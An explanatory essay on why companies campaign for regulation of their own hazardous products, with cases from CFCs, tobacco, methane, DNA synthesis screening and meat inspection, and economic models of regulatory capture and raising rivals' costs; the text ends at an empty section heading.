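# Firms that campaigned for regulation of their own hazardous products

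## Why a firm would ask to be regulated

Some makers of dangerous products have campaigned for rules on what they sell, although regulation usually costs firms money and they often lobby against it. The chemical company DuPont backed international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), coolants that damage the ozone layer, and announced in March 1988 that it would phase out their production. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) describes nearly two decades of wavering before that announcement. The cigarette maker Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the law as a compromise between the company and tobacco control groups. Developers of artificial intelligence have called for rules on their own models, but have opposed some of the rules that legislators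 then proposed.

It is unclear how unusual such requests are. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, read 3,086 of the lobbying reports that US law requires. They could not identify a position in 1,265. Of the rest, 1,434 favoured stricter rules or opposed weakening existing ones, and 387 took the opposite position. These figures probably overstate business support for regulation, because the economists selected reports containing words such as "support" or "oppose". Most filings state no position, so a company quietly fighting a rule may not be counted. The reports also covered subjects far from a firm's own hazardous product, such as copyright and labour. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses always resist regulation.

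### Terms

A hazardous product harms buyers or third parties through normal use or foreseeable misuse. Cigarettes harm smokers who use them as the maker intends. An AI model that helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers would be hazardous through misuse.

An externality is a harm that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. CFCs are a clear case because they thin the ozone layer, which exposes everyone to more ultraviolet light, including people who have never owned a refrigerator. Competition does little to reduce such harm. A manufacturer that pays for a safer coolant has to charge more for a refrigerator that cools no better, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

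An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. DuPont was a large one. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that the company dominated a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended the move and worked for it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since a good rule can happen to suit a firm. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, firms have distorted the rule but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better if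 the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because he thought the commission could be very useful to the railroads. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only what Olney expected the commission to do. By the same reasoning, a firm that asks for regulation has not yet captured a regulator.

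### Four acts that pass for support

When people say that a company "supports regulation", they may mean any of four things.

The company may simply have accepted a rule that was already coming. The American oil and gas industry did this with methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. Drahos (2025) traced the industry's position in *Breaking ranks*, using 71 confidential interviews and thousands of pages of internal documents. The trade associations opposed the federal methane rule that the Obama administration completed in 2016, and nearly all of them backed the Trump administration's effort to remove it. In 2021, as the Biden administration restored the rule, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, announced its support for federal regulation. Even a firm that would rather not have the rule has a good reason to stop objecting at that stage,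 because doing so gives it access to the officials who settle the details.

Publicly endorsing a bill or policy can mean more, particularly when no rule is on the way. Twelve oil and gas companies, including ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, declared support for federal methane rules while the Trump administration was dismantling them. But an endorsement may commit a firm to very little. Drahos notes that the companies backed some form of regulation, but that it remains unclear how strict a rule they would have accepted. In *How foes become allies*, a study of business in three decades of US climate politics, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) add that a firm can stall the political process by proposing a policy it knows will fail.

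Drafting a bill or lobbying for particular clauses goes further, because the clauses determine who has to do what. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions that closely followed a proposal from a business group whose members included BP, Duke Energy and the aluminium producer Alcoa. Much of this work happens in private meetings, and a company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists ask for exemptions.

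A firm can also restrict its own product without a law, by withdrawing it, altering it or signing an industry code. This may reduce both the harm and the demand for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Vormedal and Meckling describe how European makers of the plastic PVC lobbied for a programme of self-regulation in the 1990s, while the European Commission and Parliament were calling for drastic cuts in the heavy metals used to stabilise it.

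### Three explanations

On the responsibility view, a firm asks for regulation because it wants to reduce the harm and cannot do so alone. If it withdrew the product, or sold a safer and more expensive one, customers would turn to its competitors and the harm would continue. A law that binds every seller lets the firm make the change without losing those customers.

A firm may ask for regulation because the rule would hurt its competitors more than it hurts the firm. It may own the substitute that the rule would favour, or be big enough to spread the cost of testing and paperwork over many more sales. In some economic models, firms that survive such a rule end up with higher profits.

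On the defence view, a firm asks for a tolerable rule to avoid a stricter rule, lawsuits or a loss of public standing. It would prefer no rule at all, and its support may last only as long as the threat does.

A firm may have more than one of these motives for the same act. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and sold. The company said that the pesticide posed too great a risk to the environment, and perhaps it did. Perlman, in *For Safety or Profit*, points to commercial advantage. Once a patent runs out, other manufacturers can sell the old product cheaply, and a ban makes room for the inventor's newer, more expensive one. Her evidence comes from two decades of US pesticide regulation, in which standards routinely tightened on older, less profitable products and companies lobbied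 for stricter limits on their own. That pattern makes it more likely that Syngenta sued for commercial advantage. It does not show that the old pesticide was safe, and a rule can be worth having whatever the firm's motive for requesting it.

Political scientists often divide business support into "sincere" and "strategic", terms that are easy to misread. Vormedal and Meckling call support sincere when the policy matches the firm's material interests, and strategic when the firm would prefer something else but faces unfavourable politics. A company that backs a rule because it will ruin a rival therefore counts as sincere. The distinction separates advantage from defence fairly well, but it leaves little room for responsibility because it defines a firm's interests mainly as profit. In practice, it is useful for predicting whether support will last. Sincere support should last, but strategic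 support can turn back into opposition as soon as the political climate changes.

A firm can have several motives. By the time some oil and gas companies broke with their industry over methane, the cost of finding and fixing leaks had fallen, and several of the companies had already begun the work. Some disliked meeting different rules in different states. Investors were pressing them, and a federal rule may have let them impose costs on slower competitors. Drahos also found companies that expected regulation to improve the whole industry's reputation by forcing its worst polluters to clean up. That motive is commercial, but it depends on the harm falling, so it lies between responsibility and defence.

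A firm's public position can hide support for regulation as well as opposition to it. During the Obama years a few companies privately favoured federal methane rules but said nothing in public, partly because others in the industry regarded dissenters as "heretics". People within a company can also disagree, since the scientists who measure a product's harm, the lawyers who defend the company in court and the executives who answer for its sales have different jobs. A memo from one of them is therefore stronger evidence of its author's view than of the firm's.

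### Five questions to ask of every case

Managers have reasons to describe their motives favourably, so most of the useful evidence is about what their firms did. The same five questions apply to DuPont, Philip Morris and the AI developers.

1. What exactly did the firm request, and when? A call for "regulation" in general is compatible with opposing every actual bill. Timing matters because new science, a new competitor or a new lawsuit may have changed the firm's position shortly before it spoke.

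2. Was a law coming anyway? If it was, the firm gave up little by supporting it, and may have gained influence over the text. Support for a rule that nobody else could have passed is better evidence that the firm wanted it.

3. Who bears the cost? Two versions of a rule with the same stated purpose can burden quite different firms. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 set far more lenient sulphur dioxide requirements for existing power plants than for new ones, and Vormedal and Meckling report that many coal-burning producers came to benefit from the law as a result.

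4. Did private lobbying match public statements? One oil and gas executive told Drahos that some companies which publicly backed methane rules took a different position in private.

5. What happened afterwards? The firm may have kept up its support once the pressure eased, or dropped it. Competitors may have left the market, and the harm may or may not have fallen. Outcomes need careful handling, however. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist George Stigler for holding that one can deduce the purpose of a law from its effects, since almost any regulation produces winners, including some who never asked for it.

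### Why the motive matters

Legislators often depend on the firms they regulate for technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on the risk of capture in AI, warns that dominant technology companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. Legislators who suspect this can still pass the rule, but they know to examine its thresholds and exemptions closely. They also hear from many lobbyists. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reports a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that more than one in four US federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Macedoni and Weinberger argue that when large firms want to burden smaller ones, their backing may make a rule stricter than a government concerned only with consumers would choose.

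Health and environmental groups have to decide whether to work with a company they have usually fought. Its support may be what gets a bill through, but it may also have drawbacks that appear only later. In 1970 American health advocates worked with tobacco companies to take cigarette advertising off television and radio. Broadcasters had been obliged to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements, and that obligation lapsed when the advertisements ended. Glantz and colleagues argue that the messages had been influencing the public more than the advertisements had, and that the industry wanted the messages off the air. Regulation can also make a product seem more respectable. Philip Morris's own market research indicated that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's research announcement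 *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

A firm that asks to be regulated is volunteering for new costs on its shareholders' behalf. If its managers want an advantage, the campaign is an investment that should pay off at competitors' expense. A defensive campaign suggests that they foresee something worse, which investors would want to know about. A firm acting from responsibility may be asking its owners to accept lower profits. Some will agree, since investors were among those who pressed oil and gas companies to deal with methane. Investors too have a reason to check a company's lobbying against its speeches, because a company caught lobbying against its own public position can lose the reputation it was trying to protect.

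## The view that such firms act responsibly

People who think these firms act responsibly believe that a firm asks for a law because it cannot reduce the harm from its product alone, however much its managers care. They think asking is the most useful thing the managers can do, and better than a sacrifice that would ruin the firm without protecting anyone.

### Two firms and a safer product

Suppose two firms each sell 1,000 units of the same product a year at $10. Each unit costs $8 to make and does $5 of damage to people who live near the buyer. Either firm could make a harmless version for $2 more per unit, but would have to charge $12 to keep the same profit on each sale. Both versions work equally well for buyers, so they choose the cheaper one.

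| What the firms sell | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit | Harm to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell the original | $2,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| A sells the safer version, B the original | $0 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Both sell the safer version | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

If A switches alone, all its customers go to B and the neighbours suffer as much damage as before. A could hold its price at $10, but would then earn nothing on any sale. A private agreement is fragile because B can double its profit by breaking it while A complies. If a law bans the original, both firms charge $12 and earn what they earned before. Buyers pay $4,000 more in total, and the neighbours avoid $10,000 of damage.

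In this example the law costs the firms nothing, so their managers need only a mild concern for the neighbours to want it. That makes the responsibility view more plausible but also hard to prove, since asking for a law that costs nothing is weak evidence of concern. Real rules usually cost firms something. If one buyer in ten gives up the product at $12, each firm loses $200 a year, and a firm that still asks for the law is accepting that loss for the neighbours' safety.

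The example also assumes that the law applies to every seller, including importers, and that the safer version costs both firms the same. If it cost A $1 more and B $3 more, A would have a second reason to want the law.

Defenders of the view also argue that a firm often learns of a hazard before any official does, because it runs the tests, receives the complaints and sees what customers order. A government that waits for the harm to become public will act late. This is a good argument for firms telling the government early, but a weaker one for letting them design the rule, because a firm that knows more than its regulator can also understate the hazard.

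### Companies that screen DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA closely resemble the two-firm example. A researcher submits a genetic sequence through a website, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary work on medicines, crops and industrial microbes. But in 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University in New York reported making working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using only the published sequence. A person might therefore obtain a dangerous virus without having a sample of it.

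To reduce that risk, many companies screen their orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check who the customer is. If the software finds a match, a trained biologist decides whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material.

Companies began screening DNA orders well before the US government first advised it, in voluntary guidance issued in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) names Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, as one of the first to do so. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter showed how patchy the practice was by ordering a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. They also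 wanted to avoid more laws like a 2004 US statute on smallpox, whose wording arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine.

The companies also knew things that officials did not. In 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), showed that AI protein-design tools could produce dangerous sequences that some screening software missed. The team helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the screening software flagged all but 3 percent of the malicious orders.

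Firms began competing early over the cost of screening. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check against a preselected and continually updated list of dangerous sequences. It was faster and cheaper than having experts review doubtful orders, but less thorough. Critics objected, and the companies withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised expert review. This counts slightly against the two-firm example, in which the cheaper practice always wins. Reputation and pressure from other companies kept the stricter standard in place without a law, at least among firms that cared about their standing.

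#### What screening costs

*Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (2017) attributes most of the cost of sequence screening to ambiguous orders, which need an expert's judgement. DNA had become cheaper to make but screening had not, so screening took up a growing share of total costs. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that checking the customer behind each flagged order costs €100, and notes that some companies report costs as low as $20. Beal and Alexanian warn in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) that companies which screen also risk losing customers who prefer quick delivery and few questions.

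Advocates of compulsory screening tend to describe the cost as low. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, point to free screening software and argue that a mandate would burden few firms. This creates some tension with the two-firm argument, since the cheaper the screening is, the less a company loses by doing it alone. Nearly all the DNA suppliers and scientists interviewed for the paper said the biggest burden was uncertainty about how much screening is enough. This may partly resolve the tension, because a company that cannot tell whether it is spending more than its competitors has a reason to want an official standard even if each check is cheap.

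#### What the companies asked for

Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist, has said that most DNA makers behave well but that "there are some companies that are not good actors". The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which quotes her, reports that the consortium and leading companies have long called for policies that would close the gap and hold all companies to the same rules. Two people who work for the group co-wrote *Competitive Compliance*.

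The clearest request came in early 2026, when the DNA makers Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks backed screening rules that the government could enforce against them. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Department of Commerce to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. Companies would face audits and penalties of up to $750,000, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), the announcement from Cotton's office, lists the three companies among the bill's supporters, along with Aclid, which sells screening services and would presumably gain customers.

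Congress has not passed it. An earlier bill to require screening, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, lapsed when that Congress ended. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed the Senate bill on 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Both were still pending on 12 November, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged Congress to combine them (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, 2026). They will also lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

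A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence). The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them can still save money by not screening.

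Europe has no binding rule yet. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and by August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue. The American companies' support for the Senate bill does not commit them to accepting penalties that large.

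#### How well the case fits

These companies paid for screening for years when no law required it, and some of them then asked for a law with penalties. This is about the strongest evidence that they act responsibly, but it does not rule out other motives. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the early screening partly to concern about reputation and regulation, and they warn that a mandate would benefit larger companies, which can comply more easily. Hovde and colleagues reply that screening is a small part of operating costs, especially for specialised firms that make long or complex sequences. They add that the four companies with much of the bulk market (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) would still compete with one another. This seems a fair answer to the fear that American start-ups would suffer. It applies less to foreign competitors, and the same report recommends a mandate partly because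 it would strengthen American producers against cheaper Chinese ones.

In 2024 researchers also raised some doubt about how well the voluntary system worked. They reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA fragments from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and 12 of the 36 belonged to the consortium. The consortium called the test misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from people linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had checked the orders correctly. Even if that is right, the public had no independent way to confirm it, which is an argument for outside testing whatever the companies' motives.

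A buyer refused by one company can try another, so screening by most of the market may protect the public much less than screening by all of it. RAND cites a map of about 1,000 DNA companies in 81 countries. Of these companies, 69 were known to screen, 16 were known not to, and the practices of the rest were largely unknown. In RAND's model, compulsory screening in the EU would bring net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary guidance. Those figures depend on assumptions about very rare attacks and deserve little weight as forecasts. But the large gap between them fits the two-firm argument, because a single careless supplier can undo much of what the others achieve.

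The same reasoning applies across borders. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* points out that if one country requires its own companies to screen, customers may turn to cheaper foreign suppliers. The Senate bill is meant to prevent this by covering every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States, wherever it is based.

### Meat inspection in 1891 and 1906

Meat inspection suggests another way a rule can serve both an industry and the public. It protected buyers, who could not judge the meat for themselves, whereas DNA screening protects third parties.

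*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1992), by the economic historian Gary Libecap, begins with the refrigerated railway cars that, from about 1880, allowed Swift, Armour and a few other Chicago firms to slaughter cattle in Chicago and send the meat east, which was cheaper than sending live animals. Local butchers lost business and alleged that the Chicago beef came from diseased cattle. Meanwhile, several European countries had banned American pork, citing trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms.

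Customers had little reason to believe a packer's claim that its meat was sound, and a scandal at one firm could hurt the others. A government inspector was more credible. The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 provided for federal inspection of animals whose meat would cross state or national borders, and Germany lifted its ban on American pork the same year. Libecap argues that the law was largely a response to this loss of confidence. The large packers and the ranchers who supplied them gained when demand returned.

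In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago packing plants that had been under federal inspection for years. Government investigators confirmed many of the unsanitary conditions, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed a much stricter inspection law that would have made the packers pay for inspection and print dates on canned meat. The large packers told Congress they favoured inspection, but they fought both requirements. Congress passed a stronger inspection law, but it charged the cost to taxpayers and left out the dates.

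Historians disagree about what the packers wanted. Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argued that the large firms had long welcomed federal inspection because it reassured foreign buyers and burdened small competitors more. John Braeman, in the essay *The Square Deal in Action* (1964), gave more weight to the packers' resistance and to how Beveridge and President Theodore Roosevelt worked to overcome it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a firm can want federal inspection and still object to paying for it.

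Scholars also disagree about how serious the danger was. Libecap thought that the packers' rivals had exaggerated the disease problem, while *Arresting Contagion* (2015), by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, treats livestock disease as a serious threat that justified federal action. If Libecap is right about 1891, the main benefit of federal inspection was that buyers could trust meat that was already mostly safe. That would be a real benefit, but the packers would not have been asking for help to stop doing harm.

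### Why not simply stop?

A firm that believes its product is gravely harmful can stop selling it without a law. If it keeps selling the product while campaigning for regulation, critics may reasonably suspect that it cares more about the profit than the harm.

The usual reply is that competitors would supply the market if the firm left. Whether this is true depends on how much of the firm's business they would take over. In the two-firm example, A's 1,000 units do $5,000 of damage a year. If B replaces all of those sales with an equally harmful product, the damage stays the same. If B can replace only 30 percent of them, the damage falls by $3,500. If B replaces them all with a worse product that does $7 of damage per unit, the damage rises by $2,000, so A does less harm by staying.

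The reply therefore holds best when competitors sell a close substitute, have spare capacity and can win over customers quickly. Standard synthetic DNA roughly meets these conditions, with four large suppliers in the bulk market and many others around the world. A DNA company also has a better option than closing down, which is to refuse dangerous orders and keep supplying medical researchers. A company that does this has already stopped the sales that worry it most, and it needs a law mainly because the customers it refuses can buy elsewhere.

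The reply that rivals would take the firm's place fails when the firm is a dominant or unique supplier. If competitors would need years to build factories or work around a patent, the firm's withdrawal prevents harm for those years and gives legislators time to act. A promise to stop is then significant, as DuPont's was in 1975, when it pledged to end CFC production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. When AI developers say that less careful rivals would take their place, the strength of their argument likewise depends on how far behind those rivals are.

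The reply that competitors would sell the product anyway, even where it holds, excuses only the sales they would have made. A firm adds to the harm when it advertises to people who would never otherwise have bought the product, or invents a more dangerous version that nobody else could yet make.

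## The view that such firms seek an advantage over competitors

The two-firm example assumed that the safer version of the product cost both firms the same. According to the advantage view, a firm that asks for regulation usually expects the rule to cost its competitors more than it costs the firm itself, whatever the firm says about safety.

### How economists arrived at the idea

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists had thought of it as a remedy for market failures. An industry can ask the state for money, control over who may enter the market, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought that an established industry would usually prefer control over entry to money,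 because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler also explained why voters put up with this. A rule that costs each household a few dollars a year may be worth millions to each of a handful of firms, so the firms follow the matter closely and most households never hear of it. As a test, he looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances, because trucks threatened that business less.

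Most of Stigler's examples concern an industry that wants protection from outsiders. They do not explain why a firm would want a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman supplied that explanation in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), which describes how firms can harm competitors without selling below cost. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a rival loses money first and has to hope to recover the loss later. If it can raise the rival's costs instead, the rival has an immediate reason to produce less and charge more, so the first firm can profit at once, even if the rival survives.

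*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman 1986), a later version of the argument, lists lobbying for regulation among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs, alongside exclusive contracts and incompatible technology. The strategy is profitable if the price at which the firm can sell its present output rises by more than its own average cost. The paper also cites an antitrust case about a large coal producer that had allegedly induced the miners' union to push up wages. Every mine would pay the higher wage, but costs would rise more at mines that used more labour per ton.

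Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, connected this work to Stigler's. A firm profits equally whether it raises its rivals' costs by private means or persuades the government to do it. They also argued that the market price depends on the cost of producing the last few units that buyers want, so a rule raises the price only if it raises that cost. A rule that costs a competitor the same lump sum however much it sells reduces that competitor's profit, but it doesn't raise the price unless it drives a firm out of the market or keeps one from entering.

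Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the federal government on the costs of regulation, offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) of why politicians would agree to regulation that favors some firms over others. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. The two groups did not need to cooperate or even know about each other.

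Yandle's story also suggests that firms can profit from the details of a rule. A group with a moral aim may care much more about having a rule than about how it works, which leaves the details to people with money at stake. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes a case from the 1970s. Federal regulators in effect required new coal-burning power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have bought cleaner coal from the West. Requiring scrubbers at every new plant removed much of the reason to switch.

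### When a costly rule raises a firm's profit

Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), worked out when a firm gains from a rule that raises its own costs. In her basic model, two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce based on what it expects the other to do. A simplified version with numbers shows how this can happen.

Let firm A sell qA units and firm B sell qB, and let the price be 100 − qA − qB, so that it falls as they sell more. The rule adds cA to the cost of each unit A makes and cB to the cost of each unit B makes. To keep the sums simple, assume that production otherwise costs nothing. A's profit is then

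qA × (100 − qA − qB − cA).

If A sells one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit but lowers the price of everything else it sells. These two effects balance when

qA = (100 − qB − cA) / 2.

The same reasoning for B gives qB = (100 − qA − cB) / 2. Putting B's equation into A's produces

qA = (100 − 2cA + cB) / 3.

At that output, A's margin on each unit equals qA, so its total profit is qA squared, which rises only if A's output rises. An extra dollar of cost per unit for A reduces its output by two-thirds of a unit. An extra dollar for B increases A's output by one-third of a unit. A therefore gains from the rule only if cB is more than twice cA.

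Suppose that the rule costs A $5 a unit and B $20.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| B's output | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Price | $33.3 | $41.7 |
| A's profit | $1,111 | $1,344 |
| B's profit | $1,111 | $469 |

A now pays more to make each unit but earns 21 percent more profit. B loses well over half of its profit, and buyers pay a quarter more. A small cost advantage would not have been enough for A to benefit. If the rule cost A $5 and B $8, A's profit would fall to about $1,067, and A would prefer no rule.

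The more firms there are, the smaller the cost advantage a firm needs to gain from regulation. In an appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard shows that with N firms, a firm gains if its unit cost under the rule is below (N − 1)/N of its competitors' average. That fraction is one half with two firms and nine-tenths with ten. Firms are less likely to support a rule that foreign competitors escape. With five domestic firms and five foreign ones, a domestic firm gains only if its unit cost is below 40 percent of its domestic competitors' average.

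A firm in A's position will probably need allies. A gains $233 from the rule and B loses $642, so B would pay more to stop the rule than A would pay to get it. Salop and colleagues show that if the winners had to outbid the losers, only rules that raised the industry's combined profit would pass, and this rule lowers it. A can therefore succeed only if some politicians or voters want the rule for other reasons, as Yandle's Baptists do.

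Kennard reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. When politicians see no value in regulation, a firm like A spends almost nothing on lobbying for it, while a firm like B still spends money lobbying against it. Even a firm that would profit from a rule may therefore stay silent until a law looks possible. The timing of a firm's support is hard to interpret, because a firm that fears something worse also tends to speak up at that point.

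She also shows that helping the firms that would suffer most can lead to a weaker rule. Subsidising B's adjustment lowers the average cost of regulation, which should make a strict rule easier to pass, but it also reduces A's advantage and so gives A less reason to lobby. Governments often offer free permits or subsidies to win over opponents, and they may lose some supporters by doing so.

### Keeping new firms out

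Many rules impose costs that barely depend on how much a firm sells, such as a laboratory, a compliance department or an annual audit. If these cost $10 million a year, they take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20 percent at one with $50 million, which is more than many businesses earn in profit. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small firms, and the coverage thresholds in AI laws are partly an attempt to do so.

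An incumbent can gain from such a cost even if it has no advantage in complying with the rule. In the earlier market, where the price is 100 minus total output, two firms with no costs per unit earn $1,111 each. If a third firm enters, the price falls and each firm earns $625. Entry costs the newcomer $400, which leaves it $225, so it enters. If a rule costs every firm $300, whatever its size, the newcomer would lose $75 and stays out. The two incumbents then keep $811 each, which is $186 more than they would have earned with a third competitor and no rule.

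The rule in this example treats all three firms identically, but the incumbents benefit because they have already paid to set up their businesses and the newcomer has not. A restriction on advertising can have the same effect without any paperwork, because a new cigarette brand needs publicity more than an established leader such as Marlboro does.

In Kennard's version of the argument, a rule that raises the cost of each unit can deter new firms only if they expect high enough costs compared with the incumbents. New firms sometimes have lower costs, because they can build a modern factory while an incumbent has to refit an old one. If new firms do expect high enough costs, even the less efficient of the two incumbents may lobby for a rule just strict enough to deter them. Both incumbents would then support regulation, although the less efficient one would oppose it if there were no new firms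 to deter.

### Who lobbied for the 2009 climate bill

Kennard tested her argument on the 2009 House bill to cap carbon emissions, which would have required firms to hold tradable permits for what they emitted. She began with 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill.

Nobody could directly observe what the bill would have cost each firm, so Kennard used geography. Coal power would have become more expensive than power from cleaner sources, so a firm could expect competitors in coal-dependent areas to pay more. She measured the share of each firm's competitors in postal districts where power generation used more coal than the median and, separately, the share in districts with coal reserves. Gaps in the data left 531 firms for the first measure and about 2,700 for the second. She then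 compared firms, controlling for characteristics such as market share, productivity and whether the firm was a multinational.

Firms with more competitors in coal areas were more likely to lobby for the bill. Among all firms, roughly 8 in 1,000 supported it. Firms one standard deviation above the average on either measure were around 70 percent more likely to do so, or about 14 in 1,000. Of the firms that lobbied on the bill, Kennard estimates that nearly 35 percent backed it, and about a third of those supporters were electric utilities.

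The result is suggestive but rests on few cases, since a rate of 0.8 percent implies only about 20 supporters among 2,700 firms. When Kennard applied a statistical correction for rare events, the estimate based on coal reserves remained statistically significant, while the one based on coal use fell just short of the usual standard. Her data use the locations of company headquarters, and she found that about 15 percent of a random sample of 100 firms did not produce there. After several checks, she concluded that these location errors were unlikely to explain the result. She also calls her estimates purely correlational.

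A firm's own location in a coal area had no clear effect on whether it supported the bill. This fits poorly with the two-firm model, in which a firm's own cost matters twice as much as its competitor's and so should have had a larger effect. Kennard's explanation is that a firm in an expensive place may have newer or more efficient equipment that offsets the higher cost. That is possible, but if so, location is only a rough guide to what the bill would have cost any firm.

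#### Alcoa and Noranda

Some differences within industries were very large. Energy accounts for about 20 percent of the cost of producing aluminium. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, which by 2017 covered nearly 70 percent of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda Aluminum bought electricity for its one smelter, in New Madrid, Missouri, from a utility that generated almost all of its power from coal. Alcoa was a founding member of the business group whose proposal the House bill followed, and one of the bill's most vocal supporters. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

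Kennard presents this as an example of her theory, but it fits less well than it seems to. In her basic model, A profits because B produces less and the price rises. Aluminium sells at a world price, and in 2009 the United States imported around 60 percent of the new aluminium it used, so trouble at Noranda would hardly have affected what Alcoa could charge. By the reasoning of Salop and colleagues, a firm in such a market gains almost nothing when a domestic competitor's costs go up. Alcoa's hydropower explains why the bill would have hurt it less than Noranda, but not why Alcoa wanted the bill. The bill made special provisions, including free permits, for energy-intensive industries with foreign competitors, and a producer with low emissions may have hoped to profit from them.

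#### Xcel in Colorado

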